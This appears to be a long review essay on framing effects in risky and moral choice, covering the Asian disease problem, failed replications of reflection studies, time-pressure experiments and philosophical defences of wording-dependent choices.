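A principle that someone invents to defend a verdict may affect their later verdicts, even if it doesn't change the first. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman argues that after people invent reasons for something they have done, they often adjust their beliefs and desires to match. Someone who defends the certain programme by saying that nobody should gamble with lives might come to believe it, and then apply it to a case where the wording favours the risky programme. An experiment that measured only the first verdict would not detect this effect.

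### Whether good arguments change minds

The main objection to this view is that people do change their moral views when they hear good arguments. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this with the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument explained disgust at incest as an evolved protection against birth defects, which contraception had made irrelevant in this case. The weak one appealed to the extra love that the siblings' act brought into the world. Some participants then judged the siblings immediately, and others had time to reflect first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had time to think. If they had used that time only to defend their first reaction, the quality of the argument should not have mattered more after a delay.

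In another experiment in the same paper, participants solved puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem before they judged moral dilemmas. Those who reflected more on the puzzles gave more utilitarian judgments, meaning they more often favoured the act with the best overall outcome.

Neither result has held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications of the argument experiment with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, argument strength and reflection time had no effect on ratings, separately or together. In the second, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those who had time to reflect. FORRT's replication database lists two more failed replications of the original paper. In at least one of them, solving the puzzles first did not make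 people's judgments more utilitarian.

These failures remove the best experimental evidence that time to reflect makes people more responsive to good moral arguments. They don't show that moral arguments are ineffective in general, because incest provokes an unusually strong reaction. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber suspect that most moral beliefs are easier to change by argument than gut feelings about incest are. They cite an experiment by Leman and Duveen in which nine-year-olds compared a boy who broke six cups by accident with a boy who broke one while trying to take sweets. Most thought the first boy was naughtier. When children who disagreed discussed the question in pairs, they were five times more likely to end up blaming the boy who wanted the sweets, as adults would.

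Mercier and Sperber can therefore accept the objection while denying that it supports solitary reflection. The children heard each other's arguments, and even Paxton's participants read an argument someone else had written. A person alone with one version of the disease problem has to come up with the opposing argument, which Mercier and Sperber expect people to do badly.

A discussion partner helps most if they bring different reasons. Someone who has read the deaths version can point out to someone who read the other version that 400 people will die. If everyone in a group has read the same wording, they may only repeat the reasons it brought to mind. Mercier and Sperber cite several studies in which groups that discussed framed problems converged on the answer with the strongest reasons, rather than on the average of their members' first answers. Two groups that had read different wordings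 could then end up further apart than their members were at the start.

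## The view that answering differently to different wordings can be reasonable

The two views so far disagree about whether reasoning removes framing effects, but both treat the effects as mistakes. Some psychologists and philosophers deny that they always are. If they are right, a careful thinker may have good reason to answer two versions of a case differently, and an experiment in which deliberation makes the answers match has not shown that deliberation improved them.

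McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that description invariance rests on the assumptions that the wordings give the listener the same relevant information and that the listener's values always rank the options. They also borrow the psychologist David Funder's distinction between an error, which breaks a rule of rationality in a task that an experimenter has constructed, and a mistake, which is a bad judgment with consequences in ordinary life.

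Visual illusions show that an error isn't always a mistake. In a drawing by Roger Shepard, two tabletops of identical dimensions look different because the visual system relies on depth cues that work well in a three-dimensional world. One man who lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later doesn't experience the illusion, but he also has difficulty seeing depth. Someone who learned to ignore wording altogether might likewise do better in framing experiments but worse in conversation.

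### Whether the two versions mean the same

The two versions of the disease problem are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, doubts that most readers take it that way. Speakers often use a number as a minimum. For example, someone with $25 can truthfully tell a friend that they have $20 for a taxi.

On that reading, the certain programme saves between 200 and 600 people in the lives-saved version, but at most 200 in the deaths version, because at least 400 die. The risky programme saves 200 on average in both. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore choose the certain programme in the first version and the risky one in the second, which is the standard framing effect.

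In a 2014 experiment, Mandel gave people a similar choice about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked what the number in the certain option meant. Of those asked, 64% said it meant "at least" that many, 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The standard effect appeared among those who read the number as a minimum, but not among those who read it as exact. Given how each person had read the options, 76% had chosen the better one.

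He also changed how people read the number. When the certain option accounted for everyone ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), only 24% read the number as a minimum, and the framing effect disappeared. In another experiment, he explained that there were only 200 doses of vaccine, and 71% then read "200" as a maximum. Jou and colleagues had earlier found no framing effect when the problem included this explanation.

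These results are suggestive, but participants reported their interpretation after choosing, so some may have settled on the reading that justified their choice. It is also unclear whether "at least" is a correct reading, because the problem introduces its figures as "exact scientific estimates". Fisher, in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, argues that people should interpret a number as a minimum only if that is what it means. If it means something else, their choices follow from a misreading, and the framing effect is still a mistake.

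### What happens when the numbers are exact

If ambiguity causes the effect, adding "exactly" to the options should remove it. In Mandel's test, adding it reduced the gap from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, so the 95% interval for that reduction is about plus or minus 31 points. His data are therefore as consistent with "exactly" doing nothing as with it removing the effect entirely.

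Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per cell and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had found the same among his students. Mandel's later experiments, reported in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, also found a framing effect. The 506 participants decided what to do about a failing $600 investment. In one version they could keep "exactly one-third" of it, and in the other they could lose "exactly two-thirds". The paper attributes the earlier null result to the small sample.

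DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested complete descriptions on 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire that threatened animals. The framing effect shrank by more than half when both options stated the good and the bad outcomes, but it did not disappear.

| Experiment | Certain option chosen, gain wording | Certain option chosen, loss wording | Gap (points) |
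|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's students, "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| *Cognitive Style*, first experiment, "exactly" | 75% | 51% | 24 |
| *Cognitive Style*, second experiment, "exactly" | 65% | 48% | 17 |
| DeKay, standard descriptions | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75% | 65% | 10 |

Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the framing effect, but probably not all of it. It is unclear whether even DeKay's reduction came from removing ambiguity. A complete description makes the number exact, but it also does what the corrective view recommends by mentioning the deaths to readers who would otherwise see only the survivors. The remaining gap may come from tone. DeKay's results best fit the explanation that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", even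 when readers understand both.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A speaker's wording can be informative even when the alternative is logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two wordings information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Otherwise, the wording "leaks" information.

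In one of their experiments, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one. They were asked to pour half the water into the empty cup, then place a "half-empty" or a "half-full" cup at the edge of the table. Participants who were asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. They treated "half-empty" as a description of how the cup had changed.

Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. An earlier study found that people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other participants to describe a strong or a weak team to a manager, and those describing the strong team were more likely to mention successes.

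Suppose that half of all teams are strong, and that speakers mention successes for 80% of strong teams and 50% of weak ones, and failures for the rest. A manager who hears about successes should put the chance that the team is strong at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. A manager who hears about failures should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. Ignoring the wording would leave both at 50% and throw away evidence. Levy (2022) similarly argues in *Framing provides reasons* that a frame is implicit testimony that a rational listener should take into account.

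Leong and colleagues showed that such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. They told one group either that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots or that he had missed 60%, and asked them to estimate how a typical player performs. Participants who read the "made" wording gave lower estimates. They then showed these estimates to a second group, along with the player's full record of shots made and missed. The second group rated the player more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read the "made" wording, although they had not seen that wording themselves.

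If listeners respond to the information in a frame, they should respond less when the frame carries none. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) tested this in six experiments with 1,211 participants. Making the speaker a competitor instead of a collaborator consistently reduced the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced it only in some cases, mostly when participants saw both versions. The second result is hard for the theory to explain, because a speaker who can't choose the words reveals nothing by using them. People may notice a speaker's motives more easily than limits on what the speaker could say.

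Information leakage explains judgments of a single thing, such as a team or a treatment, better than it explains the disease problem. In the disease problem, both programmes have the same kind of wording, so a speaker who talks about lives saved is not obviously recommending the one with the certain outcome. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established that this explanation holds for risky choices.

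It is also unclear how far this view applies to moral judgment. When a friend describes a colleague's conduct as a betrayal, the word may be evidence of facts the friend hasn't mentioned. But a trolley problem states all the relevant facts, so disapproving wording can tell the reader only the speaker's moral opinion. Researchers have also done little to test the idea on social questions. According to *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a 2025 review of studies that describe an inequality as one group's advantage or the other's disadvantage, nobody has explicitly investigated whether the context of communication changes the effect of the wording.

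### When a person's values do not settle the choice

Economists call preferences complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's preferences must be complete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a precise price in mind.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If a person is exactly indifferent between the two disease programmes, they should prefer the certain programme once it saves one more person. But a person who has no view on how saving 200 people for certain compares with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone may still have no preference when the 200 becomes 201.

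McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with options scored on two attributes. Suppose someone gives the first attribute between two and three times the weight of the second. They should prefer an option that scores (5, 5) to one that scores (4, 6), because the extra point on the first attribute is worth at least two points on the second and they give up only one to get it. But if they choose (5, 5) over (4, 7.5), they give up 2.5 points, and their values don't determine whether the extra point is worth that much. They could choose one option under one wording and the other under another without ever choosing something they rank lower. More deliberation won't necessarily settle the choice, since they may have no hidden preference to discover.

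This defence works for single choices but can fail for combinations of choices. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people chose a sure gain in one problem and a gamble on losses in another. Together, those two choices were slightly worse than the opposite pair, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

The defence is also weaker for verdicts than for choices. A health official could choose the certain programme in one epidemic and the risky one in the next without choosing badly either time. But someone who calls the same act wrong under one description and permissible under another contradicts themselves. If their values leave the question open, they should say so under both descriptions.

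Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends the stronger claim that a person can knowingly value the same outcome differently under two descriptions and still be rational. His example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering her are the same act.

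Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In a true cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option they pick, they prefer another. Agamemnon's preferences form a cycle only if "following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" count as the same option. Bermúdez denies this, because he thinks people always prefer outcomes under some description. Each description draws attention to a different value and engages different emotions, and such a complex response can be appropriate when the situation is complex.

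His critics question whether this is a conflict between preferences. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, suggest that he confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon may want to obey the goddess and dread killing his child without ranking the sacrifice as a whole in two different ways. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds his argument unconvincing and complains that it barely addresses whether the frames in experiments are equivalent.

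Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, accept much of Bermúdez's conclusion but derive it from incomplete preferences. They compare such cases to that of Sartre's student, who is torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. He ranks the options differently as a son and as a citizen, and has no principle for deciding between the rankings. He has to look at his problem from both perspectives to understand it, and different wordings may prompt him to do so. Sher and McKenzie concede that there is no settled theory of how he should then combine the two perspectives.

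Bermúdez does not extend his defence to the classic experiments. He notes that their participants typically do not realize that the two versions are equivalent, and tend to back down when someone points this out. Unlike Agamemnon, who knows that both descriptions fit the same act, a participant who has read only about lives saved has no second description to weigh.

### Whether people disown the influence of wording

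Because the two versions might not be equivalent, Kahneman and Tversky left that judgment to the people making the choice, once they had considered both. They reported that people were typically puzzled by their own conflicting answers and wanted to be consistent, but they gave no figures.

In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, some participants answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. Of these, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same. The remaining 31% and 53% did not see their answers as an error.

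McKenzie and colleagues went further and gave people arguments on both sides. They describe three experiments, which have not yet been published in full, and do not report sample sizes. The first concerned a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart made it obvious that the two statements were equivalent. One group of participants read an argument that the patient should ignore the wording because the outcomes are the same. A second group read that the patient should take account of the wording because it may convey the doctor's attitude. A third group read both, and a fourth read neither. Just over half of participants thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments made no significant difference.

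In the second experiment, people rated how lean ground beef was when labeled "85% lean" and when labeled "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The experimenters then showed them the two versions side by side and explained that only the wording differed. When allowed to revise their ratings, 15% did, mostly to make them equal. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 4.7, or somewhat unreasonable, but it was 6.4 among those who had given different ratings and 3.3 among those who had not. After everyone had read arguments on both sides, the overall average rose to 5.4, a slight move away from description invariance.

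In the third experiment, which used a slightly modified disease problem, 71% of participants chose the certain programme in the lives-saved version and 55% chose it in the deaths version. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among those who had shown a framing effect, and 0.1 among the rest. This time the argument against invariance was that a problem can legitimately be seen from several perspectives, such as guaranteeing some survivors or keeping open a chance of saving everyone. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much effect. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard test of their understanding of the arguments.

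People who had just given two different answers had a motive to call that reasonable, so their ratings may be partly post hoc reasoning. The doctor experiment avoids this problem because participants were judging somebody else's patient and had no answer of their own to defend. It is the best evidence that people can sincerely approve of being influenced by wording, though in this case the wording reflected a real source of information, the doctor's attitude. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and they cite a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that used another approach and got rather different results.

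### A test for any pair of wordings

To apply Kahneman and Tversky's standard to any item in a framing experiment, we can ask whether the person would endorse the wording's influence after seeing both versions. If not, the effect is a mistake by their own standards, and reasoning that removes it has helped them. But a smaller gap between answers to the two versions is not necessarily an improvement if the person would endorse that influence.

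People can endorse an influence for a bad reason, so a "yes" alone doesn't show that the influence was reasonable. Someone who says that "200 saved" meant at least 200 can read the version with "exactly" and answer again. Someone who took the wording as a hint can consider whether they would still want to follow it if a coin toss had picked the words, as effectively happens in a randomized experiment. Someone who thinks that either programme is defensible should be willing to say so under both wordings, instead of insisting on a different programme each time.

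An experimenter should also put the endorsement question to some people who have not yet judged either version, because they have less to defend. The question can itself be framed in terms of being "misled" by the wording or "learning" from it, and asking it both ways would show how far the endorsement depends on the phrasing. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, describes how supporters of nudging use this kind of instability to argue that there is little point in asking people what they really want.

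The test gives different results for different items. A patient could reasonably endorse being influenced by a doctor's words in a consultation, but not by a leaflet whose wording the hospital had picked at random. In the trolley problem, respondents already know the outcome, so anyone who wants their verdict to depend on whether the description mentions saving or killing needs to explain what else they learned from the word.

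## Time pressure, forced delay and written justification in experiments on people

Psychologists have tried to change how much people think about a framed choice by limiting their time, making them wait, or asking for written reasons. Short limits should widen the framing gap and waiting or writing should narrow it if the corrective view is right, whereas the opposing view implies no such benefit from waiting or writing. The results fit neither view neatly. Limits of about one second widen the gap, but limits of about 40 seconds narrow it. Written reasons have narrowed it in several small experiments but not in others.

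### Choices made in about a second

In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich asked 195 students in California to make choices about imaginary money. For example, a student might receive $78 and then choose between a sure option and a gamble. The sure option was worded as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", which are equivalent. The gamble was a pie chart showing a 26% chance of keeping all $78 and a 74% chance of losing it. Each student made 144 such choices with no time limit and 144 with a one-second limit, half of them in each wording.

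Without a time limit, students gambled in 40% of trials with the "keep" wording and 59% with the "lose" wording. With the limit, they gambled in 31% and 65%, so the gap grew from 19 points to 34. Guessing cannot explain this, because random answers would shrink the gap. But students read "Respond Quickly" in the timed trials, while in the untimed trials most read "Maximize Your Money" and all saw their winnings after every choice. These reminders may have encouraged them to calculate, whatever the time limit.

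Two more experiments in the same paper, with students in Bremen, gave the same feedback in both conditions and paid participants for their points. One tested 13 students over four sessions. The other tested 52 and compared a one-second limit with a three-second one. In both experiments, the gap was larger under the tighter limit.

Another experiment in Bremen, published in 2018, used the same method with lives instead of money. Its 43 students chose between treatments or programmes for leukaemia, AIDS or an unusual infection. If 80 people were affected, the sure option might read "48 will be saved" or "32 will die". The framing gap was 10 points when students had three seconds and 26 when they had one. The three-second trials always came first within a session, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference.

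Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention*, then repeated the money experiment with a preregistered plan and an eye tracker. They also found a much larger gap under a one-second limit:

| Experiment | Participants | Outcomes | Gap with short limit | Gap with more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, first | 195 | Imaginary money | 34 points (1 second) | 19 points (no limit) |
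| Guo and colleagues, second | 13 | Points worth money | 18 points (1.25 seconds) | 13 points (no limit) |
| Guo and colleagues, third | 52 | Points worth money | 14 points (1 second) | 4 points (3 seconds) |
| Disease experiment in Bremen | 43 | Lives | 26 points (1 second) | 10 points (3 seconds) |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | Points worth money | 30 points (1 second) | 12 points (no limit) |

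The effect goes in the same direction every time, which is good evidence that it is real for this kind of task. The evidence about deliberation is weaker, because these experiments compare very fast choices with fast ones and can't show what a minute of reflection would do. Even with no time limit, participants in Guo's first two experiments took only about two seconds per choice on average. The students choosing between disease programmes took 1.3 seconds when allowed three.

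The eye-tracking data also suggest that the short limit often stopped people from looking at both options, a simpler effect than stopping them from correcting a first impression. In 54% of the timed trials, participants chose after looking at only one option, compared with 12% of the untimed trials. When they had looked at only one option, they nearly always chose it, and the wording influenced which one they looked at. Under the time limit, people looked first at the sure option in 68% of trials when it was a gain but only 40% when it was a loss. They could probably recognise a sure gain from the corner of their eye, because it filled its whole pie chart with the shade of grey that stood for gains.

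Roberts and colleagues conclude that time pressure can enlarge framing effects without any conflict between emotion and reason. A participant who has not looked at the gamble cannot weigh it against the sure option. This explanation doesn't extend easily to people who read the disease problem on paper, because they would normally read about both programmes before choosing.

Another odd feature of their results is that extra time changed choices only in the gain wording, where gambling rose from 34% to 52%. In the loss wording it stayed at 64%. The scoring may have contributed to this pattern. Participants kept the points from a block of trials only if they earned at least 1,050, and the experimenters told them they couldn't reach that total by always choosing the sure option. Those with time to think therefore had a reason to gamble more that was unrelated to recognizing that the two wordings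 described the same options.

### Limits of half a minute or more

As Guo and colleagues describe the experiment, Svenson and Benson (1993) had participants choose between lotteries and answer the disease problem, and found that a 40-second time limit reduced framing effects. In *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007), Igou and Bless also found a weaker framing effect when people had to answer within 35 seconds than when they had 95.

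Igou and Bless explain this by proposing that people with enough time and motivation fill in what a description leaves out. If what they add fits the wording, thinking longer strengthens the effect. Someone who reads that 400 people will die might spend the extra time imagining those deaths. Their explanation is close to the view that people use reasoning to build a case for the answer the wording suggested, but it doesn't assume that people want to defend that answer.

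But the finding rests on small groups. Igou and Bless, like several others in this literature, analysed between 25 and 45 people per condition, each of whom made one choice. The 95% interval for a change in the gap is about plus or minus 29 percentage points with 45 people in each of the four conditions, and plus or minus 39 with 25. Experiments this small can detect only very large changes, and the changes they do detect are likely to be overestimated.

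If both sets of results are right, the different time limits may explain the conflict. The disease problem is about 80 words long and takes roughly 20 seconds to read, so a 35-second limit leaves perhaps 15 seconds for thinking and a 95-second limit leaves 75. Framing effects could be large in the first half-second, shrink once people have taken in both options, and grow again over the next minute as they elaborate on what they have read. This pattern is a guess, because no experiment described here covers that whole range with one task.

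The format is another possible explanation. Roberts and colleagues point out that time pressure has increased framing effects in experiments that used pictures and reduced them in experiments that relied on text. People can take in the colour of a pie chart without looking straight at it, but they have to read a sentence. The disease experiment in Bremen used pie charts for a choice about lives and gave the same result as pie charts with money, so the subject of the choice is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups of experiments.

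Repetition could also matter. Participants in the one-second experiments made hundreds of choices and saw the same problem in both wordings, so those with more time had a chance to notice that "Keep $20" and "Lose $58" were equivalent. Igou and Bless's participants made only one choice, so they had no second wording to compare. This explanation would fit LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding that thoughtful people are more consistent only when they see both versions. If so, we can learn little from the one-second experiments about someone who reads a single version of a moral problem.

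These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments in the table all used very short time limits, pie charts, many trials and both wordings. A better test would give each person one written problem and start the clock only after they had read both options. If people given one second showed a larger gap than people given fifteen, a little thought would reduce the gap even without pictures or repetition. If people given a further minute showed a larger gap than the fifteen-second group, Igou and Bless would be right about longer reflection.

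If time pressure generally made people more cautious about gains and bolder about losses, it should do so with actual gains and losses, not only when one outcome is worded in two ways. *Tempus Fugit* reports two experiments with actual gains and losses, in which time pressure left attitudes to risky gains unchanged and made people more cautious about losses. But the experiments were fairly small, with 176 and 95 participants, and did not separate a change in attitude from an increase in careless answers. If most people gamble to avoid a loss, and a four-second limit leads some of them to pick at random, the group will look more cautious even though nobody's attitude has changed.

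Experimenters can also hinder deliberation by giving people something to remember while they choose. Whitney and colleagues (2008) found that this memory load neither increased nor decreased the framing effect. If people failed to correct their first answers because they lacked mental capacity, the load should have increased the effect.

### Asking for reasons

Takemura (1994) reported the most striking evidence that written justification reduces framing effects. According to Mandel and Kapler's *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, some participants justified their choice in the disease problem in their own words, while others only chose. The framing effect disappeared among those who wrote a justification.

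Takemura's earlier experiment, from 1993, had a different result. Among participants who justified their choices, 54% chose the risky option in the gain version and 81% in the loss version. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people preferred the risky option under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that framing effects should be measured by how far choices shift, even if the majority preference stays the same. They are right, since the gap between the two versions was still 27 points, compared with 50 in the original experiment.

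Miller and Fagley (1991) asked half their participants to explain their choices in the disease problem and in some monetary gambles. The wording had a statistically significant effect only on those who gave no explanation, but this doesn't show that the effect differed reliably between the two groups. The experiment also failed to reproduce several well-established framing effects even among people who gave no explanation, so its participants or materials may have been unusual.

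Sieck and Yates (1997) found a smaller framing effect in the disease problem when people justified their answers, but only after they had spent 50 minutes thinking about a problem, which is longer than almost anyone spends on a survey question. This suggests that extended written reflection can help, but it is little evidence that a sentence or two of explanation is enough.

Almashat and colleagues (2008) asked participants to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before making a medical decision, and this reduced the framing effect. People asked only to justify a choice can choose first and then write down whatever supports it, but listing the disadvantages of both treatments requires them to look for reasons the wording did not bring to mind. If deliberation is risky because it gives more weight to a one-sided set of reasons, this instruction addresses that risk directly.

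Lee and Lee (2009, *Korean Journal of Cognitive and Biological Psychology*) asked one group to base its choices on reasons. In a problem about lives, that group showed no significant framing effect, while a control group did. This agrees with Takemura's 1994 result, though both studies compare a significant effect with a non-significant one.

However, Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990) asked all their participants for reasons and still found framing effects. Without a comparison group, their results don't show whether giving reasons made the effects smaller, but they do show that it isn't enough to remove them. In a larger experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir found no reduction in framing effects when participants gave reasons.

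These experiments suggest that some kinds of writing may reduce the framing gap, but that a brief request for reasons probably does not reliably remove it. They are closer to moral judgment than the one-second experiments, because most of them used the disease problem and gave people time to consider it. But participants still chose a programme or a treatment rather than judging whether somebody had acted wrongly, and people asked to defend that kind of verdict may be more committed to it.

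### Whether the instructions make people think

If an instruction to deliberate doesn't reduce framing effects, deliberation may not help, or the instruction may not have made people deliberate. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, tested several common instructions in an online experiment with 1,748 people. Participants answered four short riddles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people say that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now first, when the runner is actually second.

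Asking people to think for at least 20 seconds per riddle had almost no effect on their scores (d = 0.05 compared with people who had no extra task, and 0.03 compared with people who first did an unrelated writing task). Asking them to justify each answer in a sentence or more had a moderate effect (d = 0.47 and 0.40). So did a short training exercise that showed them three common reasoning errors and explained the right answers (d = 0.52 and 0.45). Combining the training with justification had no clear additional benefit.

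The delay may have failed because it added little time. People in the two control groups already averaged about 19 seconds per riddle, and the delay group was asked to take only 20. Even so, 45% of the delay group answered at least one riddle too soon. The delay group averaged about 23 seconds per riddle, compared with 62 in the justification group, which includes time spent typing.

People who obeyed the delay scored higher than those who didn't, 2.70 out of 4 against 2.02. That difference can't be attributed to the delay, because careful people are more likely both to follow instructions and to solve riddles, so Isler and colleagues were right to keep everyone in the main analysis.

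A larger comparison in 2022, with 3,667 people and five reasoning problems, blocked answers for 10 or 20 seconds. The forced delay still didn't improve performance, so the failure of delay can't be explained entirely by people ignoring instructions to wait. Asking people to justify their answers slightly improved performance relative to the combined control groups (d below 0.20). When the researchers compared the two control groups separately, the difference was significant for only one. The most effective instruction was a longer training exercise, in which people read explanations of the errors and summarized what they had learned.

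The same comparison shows a problem with time pressure. Only 30% of answers met the five-second limit, and the typical answer took seven seconds. Time pressure increased not only the tempting wrong answers, as researchers intend, but also other wrong answers, so some participants were probably guessing or misreading. In a framing experiment, that would shrink the gap between framings and could look like evidence that framing effects need time to develop. Guessing and misreading might explain the results with 35- and 40-second limits, though those limits were much more generous.

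Success on riddles doesn't guarantee success on framing problems, because explaining the first answer to a framing problem reveals no contradiction. Isler and colleagues acknowledge that the training may also work partly by giving people practice on similar questions. These comparisons are therefore most useful for interpreting null results. If a framing experiment used a short delay and found no effect, it probably didn't test deliberation.

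### Whether reflective people are less affected

Researchers can also compare people who habitually think more with those who think less, rather than trying to make people think. Mandel and Kapler did this in two investment experiments, reported in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*. The 190 students and 316 online workers answered puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and rated how comfortable they were with numbers, how open they were to opposing evidence and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. None of these measures significantly predicted whether people chose the option their wording favoured. Nor did a scale of intuitive thinking in the second experiment.

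Mandel and Kapler conclude that framing effects can't be due largely to quick, intuitive thinking, but their data don't quite support so strong a claim. Across all 506 participants, the correlations between the four shared measures and frame-consistent choice were no larger than 0.08, each with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. About 60% of choices were frame-consistent. At that rate, a correlation of 0.08 means that a difference of one standard deviation in thinking style goes with a difference of about 8 points in the framing gap, which was only about 20 points overall. The experiments make a very strong relationship unlikely, but a moderate one in either direction is still possible.

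Later studies in which each person made many choices have not settled whether thinking style is related to the size of the framing effect. The two were unrelated among the 43 students in the Bremen disease experiment but related among 262 people who made 80 similar choices online. Thinking style did not predict how often a person in either group answered the same problem differently under the two wordings.

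How much people enjoy thinking in general is also a poor measure of how they handle a particular problem, especially when they see only one version of it. Null results of this kind are therefore evidence against the idea that thoughtful people are protected from framing, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they restated the problem.

### Correcting the first answer or letting it fade

If thinking longer does shrink the framing gap, the cause may be the delay itself rather than people reasoning their way past the wording. One group of psychologists proposes that in a given situation, one response, which they call the dominant response, usually comes to mind before the others. Deliberation delays action, and during the delay the dominant response weakens while alternatives grow stronger. In an experiment with two options, anyone who drops the dominant response has to choose the other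 one. If the experimenter has made that other option the more rational answer, deliberation will look like good reasoning.

Some of the evidence comes from three- and four-year-olds, who make fewer mistakes after a delay of a few seconds in tasks where the tempting response is wrong. For example, they may have to say "night" when shown a picture of the sun. In one such experiment, the delay helped even when a distracting task kept the children from using it to work out the answer.

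Three experiments by the same researchers, with 175 school and university students, tested the proposal on framing. Participants bargained over land, choosing repeatedly between a sure share and a gamble on a larger one, with outcomes described as gains or losses. Some memorized a plan to think carefully. Others memorized a plan to respond fast and spontaneously, or made no plan. In all three experiments, the framing effect was smaller among people who planned to think carefully.

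The experimenters also varied which option was worth more on average. Careful thinking did not make people choose the better option more often, as it should have if it had led them to work out each option's value. The result also rules out the possibility that the careful group simply answered more at random. That would have made the options' value affect their choices less, but it had about the same effect as it did without careful thinking.

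It doesn't rule out correction, however. A person needs only subtraction to see that losing 16 of 20 hectares means keeping 4, and could restate every problem this way while still ignoring the probabilities. One of the three experiments is also hard to explain with a theory based on delay. The people who planned to think carefully took no longer than the control group, about 8.5 seconds per choice, yet showed a smaller framing effect.

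Other experiments could separate the two accounts more clearly, because they predict different results:

| Test | If people correct the first answer | If the first answer only fades |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the delay with a distracting task | The framing gap stays about the same | The gap shrinks |
| Use problems where the first answer is also the better one | People keep it | People abandon it more often |
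| Offer several alternatives to the first answer | People settle on the same option under both wordings | People move to whatever comes to mind next, which may differ between wordings |

Some evidence on the second of these tests comes from a 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, though it did not involve framing. People chose a poster to take home, and those told to deliberate were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Their first reaction to a picture was presumably a good guide to whether they would enjoy it. The proposal's interpretation is that deliberation weakened a first response that happened to be right. But the participants might also have reasoned badly, by giving too much weight to qualities that are easy to put into words.

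The compulsory delays in the 2022 comparison are evidence against the proposal that waiting alone weakens a first answer. Its reasoning problems prompt a strong first answer, but a wait of 10 or 20 seconds did not reliably make that answer less common. People may, however, have decided within a few seconds and then waited for the button to unlock, in which case the delay came after the decision. A distracting task that began as soon as they had read the options would make such early decisions harder. If the framing gap shrank even with this task, the wait alone would be enough to explain it.

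## Philosophers and lay people asked to reflect on moral and philosophical cases

Most participants in the experiments above were students or online workers, who may never have thought about such problems. If anyone benefits from reflection, professional philosophers should. They evaluate imagined cases for a living, many already know about framing effects, and they do unusually well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Some philosophers therefore argue, in what is known as the expertise defence, that surveys of the public don't show how reliable professional judgments are.

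### Philosophers and the disease problem

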